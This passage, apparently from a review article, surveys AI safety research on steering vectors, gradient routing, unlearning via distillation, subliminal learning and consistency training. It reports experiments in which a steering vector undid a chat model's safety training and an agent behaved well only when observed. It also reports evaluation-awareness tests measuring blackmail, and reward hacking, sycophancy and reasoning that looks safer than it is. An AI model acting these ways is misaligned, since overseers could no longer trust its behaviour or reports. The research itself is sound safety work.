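They also had a theoretical reason to prefer editing activations to prompting. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but has never seen text that is both eloquent and mathematical. There may be no prompt that makes it write eloquent mathematics, but adding activations might switch on both abilities at once. The argument is plausible, but the experiments mostly tested simpler things, such as topic and tone.

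Adding a vector for weddings at layer 6, where it worked best, made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs contain wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. In a separate test, adding the vector at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1 made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and left it about as good at predicting others. Vectors for a range of other topics, except art, made the model discuss those topics 5–20% more often.

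A later version of the paper tested newer models. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, steering reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, the lowest of the methods compared, but made the text less fluent. On LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering also beat the other methods at continuing negative film reviews in a positive tone.

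### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up whatever else happens to differ between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper Turner co-wrote, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one that shows a certain behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

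$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_p) - \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the two answers, and $\mathbf{a}_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$. The researchers add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 models. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, on 50 questions not used to make the vectors.

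| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

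Steering worked in both directions for six of the behaviours, all except sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where adding the vector slightly lowered the score. The method worked better when models wrote freely. When asked about eating only dessert for every meal, the 7-billion-parameter version called it "a great idea" with the sycophancy vector added and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted. But finetuning the smaller model on the sycophancy questions did not carry over to free writing.

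Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering to using a system prompt, a written instruction to behave in a certain way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and using both usually had the largest effect. Steering did little harm to the model's scores on a test of general knowledge, although large coefficients made its writing worse.

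### Searching for unknown behaviours

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. Andrew Mack, whom Turner mentored in MATS in early 2024, tried to do without that in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. His method searches for a vector that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, the search solves this problem:

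$$\max_{v} \; \sum_t \lVert z_t(v) - z_t(0) \rVert^p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert = R$$

Here $z_t(v)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at the later layer after adding $v$ at the earlier one, and $R$ fixes the vector's length. A larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Each random starting point can lead to a different vector, and a person reads what the model writes with each vector added. The length has to be right, because vectors that are too short do nothing and ones that are too long produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length usually just rephrase the normal answer, so the search seems to find directions the model uses.

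Mack trained 32 vectors on one harmful request to a chat model. Most only reworded the refusal, but a few undid the model's safety training, and subtracting one of those made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes. In a smaller model, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem made it reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. The method also revealed hidden behaviours that Mack had deliberately trained into a model, though it missed subtler ones. He judged the results mostly by reading outputs, so they are better evidence of what the method can find than of how often it finds it. His follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, trains a small network to imitate the effect of changes to activations across ten or more layers, and takes steering vectors from that network's weights.

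### How steering has held up

In 2024 Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use steering to make Google's Gemini 1.5 models more truthful. They trained steering vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the first version of the smaller model, Flash, this raised accuracy on new questions by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by 4. Google's updated version of Flash learned much better from examples, and prompting reached 95% accuracy against 92.6% for steering. An internal client at Google then switched from strongly preferring steered models to strongly preferring prompted ones.

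Turner and Kurzeja also found problems with their earlier successes. An apparent improvement on a second test came from a data error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. They came to think the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was a poor test, and the vector might only have helped the model spot patterns in the test. They called the result largely negative and ended the project.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compared methods more broadly on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting was the best way to get a model to write about a chosen concept, followed by finetuning, with existing steering methods behind both. Averaged activation differences of the kind used on Llama 2 were among the best tools for detecting a concept in text, so they may be more useful for monitoring models than for controlling them. *Toward universal steering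 and monitoring of AI models* (2025), however, reports that steering with vectors for general concepts can reduce misaligned behaviour and improve capabilities, and that the vectors carry over from one human language to another.

Steering is also unreliable from one prompt to the next. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors made from seven types of prompt. All of them pushed in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite. Vectors worked better when the activation differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another cause of unreliability, which is that the method adds the same amount of a behaviour however much is already present. A model that is about to refuse and one that is about to comply therefore end up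 with different amounts of it.

AI laboratories have since used steering in safety tests. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. In 2025 Anthropic used steering to try to suppress this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and see whether the model would then behave worse. But it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the suppressed awareness or just from the disturbance caused by steering. According to the news site gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of test on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, using unrelated vectors as a control. A vector about placing things on shelves changed the rate of blackmail as much as one about being tested. If so, a change in behaviour after steering is poor evidence that awareness of the test was responsible.

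More capable models may also resist steering. In a reply to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, one reader compared a steering vector to a drug whose effects a person can notice and try to counteract, and suspected that language models would respond similarly. This is still a conjecture, but if true, it would be a serious problem for anyone relying on steering to control an uncooperative model. By then, Turner had moved on to training methods, including one that teaches a model to have the same activations with and without a misleading cue.

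## Training methods that control what a network learns

Steering works on a trained network, so someone first has to find the relevant activations. In summer 2024 the group tried choosing before training which part of a network would learn a capability, so that developers could later delete that part.

### Gradient routing

Training computes gradients by working backwards through the layers, from the error in the output to the parameters that caused it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block part of this backward flow, and the part they block depends on the training example. Suppose a layer produces activations $a$, and the user supplies a mask $m$ of ones and zeros for this example. The layer then passes on:

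$$a' = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\text{stop}(a)$ returns $a$, but training treats the result as a constant. The two terms add up to $a$, so the mask does not affect the network's output on this example. Gradients flow back only through activations where the mask is 1, so the example changes only the parameters that feed those activations.

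Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The mask limited gradients from images of 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and gradients from images of 5–9 to the other 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers discouraged the encoder from using both halves for every digit. To test the separation, the researchers trained another decoder on the second half alone, without letting it influence the encoder. It rebuilt 5–9 well but produced nearly the same picture for every image of 0–4. Leaving digits out of the training data would not have had this effect, because an encoder trained on only five of the digits still produces numbers that a decoder can use to rebuild the others.

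The method can also affect data that the mask does not cover. In a 303-million-parameter language model, the team routed the word "California" to a single activation. The words most closely tied to that activation afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the team had routed. They call this effect absorption. They attribute it to the network reusing a region's features for a topic on related text, which leaves less error to correct elsewhere.

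Absorption matters most when developers cannot label all the harmful data. The team trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict the fifth of them that mention trees, forests or woodland. They added extra neurons, used gradient routing to send words from those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. This held even after the model was retrained on 64 tree stories. When all the tree stories were labelled, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

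A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, on both virology text (by 1.69) and ordinary web text (by 1.94). After the model was briefly trained on web text to repair the damage and then retrained on two virology documents, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology but only 0.03 above on web text. One reader objected that repeating two documents was a weak test of relearning. The researchers then retrained the model on its ordinary training mix, and virology loss remained elevated by about 0.1.

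The reinforcement learning experiment is closest to shard theory because it lets an unwanted motivation form and then switches it off. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and its designers want it to reach the diamond. They can see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent can tell which squares they can see. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for reaching either one, except when the designers saw it reach the ghost. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when watched and to go to a nearby ghost when not.

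With gradient routing, the designers instead gave the network two modules. When they could see the outcome, only the module for that outcome learned from it, and otherwise both did. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many squares observed. The method requires the remaining module to behave coherently on its own, and Cloud and colleagues expect that it often won't in more complicated systems.

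### Gradient routing at larger scale

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of parameters instead of activations, which does less harm to the rest of the network. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then deleted these and finetuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a normal model. That took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, needed only 50 steps.

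The method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. In a separate test on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the network in larger models. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction error, because their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which Cloud co-wrote, introduces a method called GRAM and tests it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. A developer can then give a trusted virologist the model with its virology module and everyone else the model without it. The paper measures performance as the share of normal training compute that would give the same loss. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was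 meant to keep, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Even a model that never saw the topic scores that high because other stories teach most of the same language.

On realistic subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, removing a capability had a larger effect in larger models, while the loss of other abilities stayed small. GRAM closely matched filtering throughout, and one training run produced five versions of the model with a fifth of the compute needed to train them separately. These results remove much of the doubt about whether gradient routing would scale, though 5 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The simulated attacker also had only about half a million tokens for retraining the model, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some capability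 even from filtered models.

Gradient routing normally has to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In the adapted method, new experts are trained on hazardous text while the original experts are trained on general text without the new ones, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays.

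### Unlearning followed by distillation

Developers more often try to remove a capability by finetuning the finished model until it performs badly on the unwanted material. A little more finetuning usually brings the capability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens even when the model's outputs give no sign of the capability after unlearning.

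The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they finetuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so traces of Korean must have survived in its parameters. A randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

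This suggests suppressing the capability in the usual way and then distilling the network, which means training a new "student" network to reproduce the outputs of the original "teacher". The capability is harder to retrain into the student because the student never had the teacher's parameters and the teacher's outputs show little of the capability. How well this works depends on how well the teacher was made to unlearn. In an arithmetic test, one unlearning method left the teacher 62% accurate at addition and subtraction and 6.8% accurate at the unwanted multiplication and division. Its student was less robust to relearning than the student of a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%.

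Training a student from scratch is expensive. The group's cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to erase. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. Distillation then repairs the damage, usually until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on wanted tasks. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. The value of $\beta$ matters much less, and shrinking the parameters without adding noise can also work.

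On the language and arithmetic tasks, small models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B, UNDO again slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used data equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

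### Subliminal learning and its bearing on UNDO

UNDO relies on a student learning only what its teacher's outputs show. "Subliminal Learning" (2025), which Cloud led outside the group, casts doubt on this. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output containing anything else. A student finetuned on these numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. The researchers explained this with a theorem: if student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also tends to make the student more like the teacher in general. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

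Nief, Fu and colleagues later disputed how general the effect is. Their paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes it to LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. In their tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

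Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect without LoRA and between models with different starting parameters, training data and sizes. Sharing a base model with the teacher still made a large difference when students learned from numbers. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher acquired the preference more strongly than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

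UNDO also trains on those full probabilities, and its student starts from a partial copy of the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of distillation transfers misalignment more strongly than finetuning on the teacher's text does. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the theory as applying to any student that starts close enough to its teacher, which could include an UNDO student with a small $\alpha$.

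None of these papers tests UNDO, and apparently nobody has published such a test. The analogy is imperfect, because a cat-loving teacher shows its preference when asked, while an unlearned teacher is not supposed to show the capability at all. But UNDO students with little noise do relearn faster. The noise may have left traces of the capability in place, or distillation may have restored some of them, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations.

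Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a possible safeguard in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They compare how several datasets from the same teacher change a network's parameters, and remove the change common to all of them. This suppressed animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for.

### Consistency training

While at Google DeepMind, Turner worked with Alex Irpan and others on making models ignore irrelevant cues. A model may answer "What is 2 + 2?" correctly but change its answer if the prompt adds that a maths expert usually picks the wrong option. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat its safety training. Developers usually finetune on fixed sets of good answers, which go out of date as policies change and models improve. Consistency training instead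 takes the model's own current answer to the prompt without the cue and uses it as the target for the prompt with the cue.

In the output-based form, which James Chua and colleagues had introduced, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. The activation-based form, which is new, trains the model to have the same activations $h$ on both prompts, at every layer $\ell$ and every matching token $t$:

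$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \left\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{cue}}) - \text{stop}\big(h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \right\rVert^2$$

As in gradient routing, $\text{stop}$ makes its argument a constant, so training changes only the activations on the prompt with the cue. Both forms made Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. They reduced sycophancy about equally, but the output-based form worked better against jailbreaks.

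The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it does not. They finetuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the two kinds described above. Each figure is based on 20 runs. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

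| Fault | Activation-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading correlations | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is fragile because it takes many different forms, whereas sycophantic models agree with users in much the same way each time. The output-based increase in sycophancy varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. Africa and Mani also explain why Turner's team saw the opposite result. Gemini's answers to clean prompts were mostly fine, but Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without a cue, so training reproduced the sycophancy. The two studies are therefore compatible, but a developer needs to check a model's ordinary answers before using them as the standard for training.

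Two projects from MATS 8.0 also dealt with the side effects of imperfect training signals. Recontextualization, which Turner lists among the group's work, is meant to reduce specification gaming without correcting the faulty specification. Researchers collect a model's answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then train the model to give the same answers under a prompt that allows cheating. The other project found that penalising bad outputs can make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, look safer than it is, even if the penalty is based only on the outputs.

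### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The worry that models may imitate the stereotype of a reward-seeking AI is part of a broader argument that Turner made in a 2025 essay. Fiction and research often predict that AI systems will deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on these predictions may come to fulfil them. Developers could filter out such text or add text about well-behaved AIs.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank after the usual training that turns a model into an assistant, but did not disappear. This is good evidence for Turner's mechanism, though only in fairly small models and with synthetic documents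 added in bulk.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such effects last. Midtraining continues pretraining on chosen documents before a model learns to act as an assistant. The researchers midtrained models on documents about fictional dispatchers who choose ships for trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They then finetuned the models on 8,192 choices in which both motives led to the same ship, and tested them on choices where the motives conflicted.

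After 190 million tokens of midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if the midtraining documents were about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if they were about profit. Replacing just 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. Midtraining transferred only partly to rules that the finetuning never demonstrated, raising compliance with them from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without examples of anyone following them.

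These experiments test Turner's argument only indirectly, since the documents concern an invented trading world rather than misaligned AI. They suggest that later training can easily override what a model has read, for better or worse. The effects that Tice and colleagues found may have lasted because ordinary assistant training seldom contradicts the earlier text so directly. The override was also hard to detect in conversation, because the charter-trained model that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the one that followed it.
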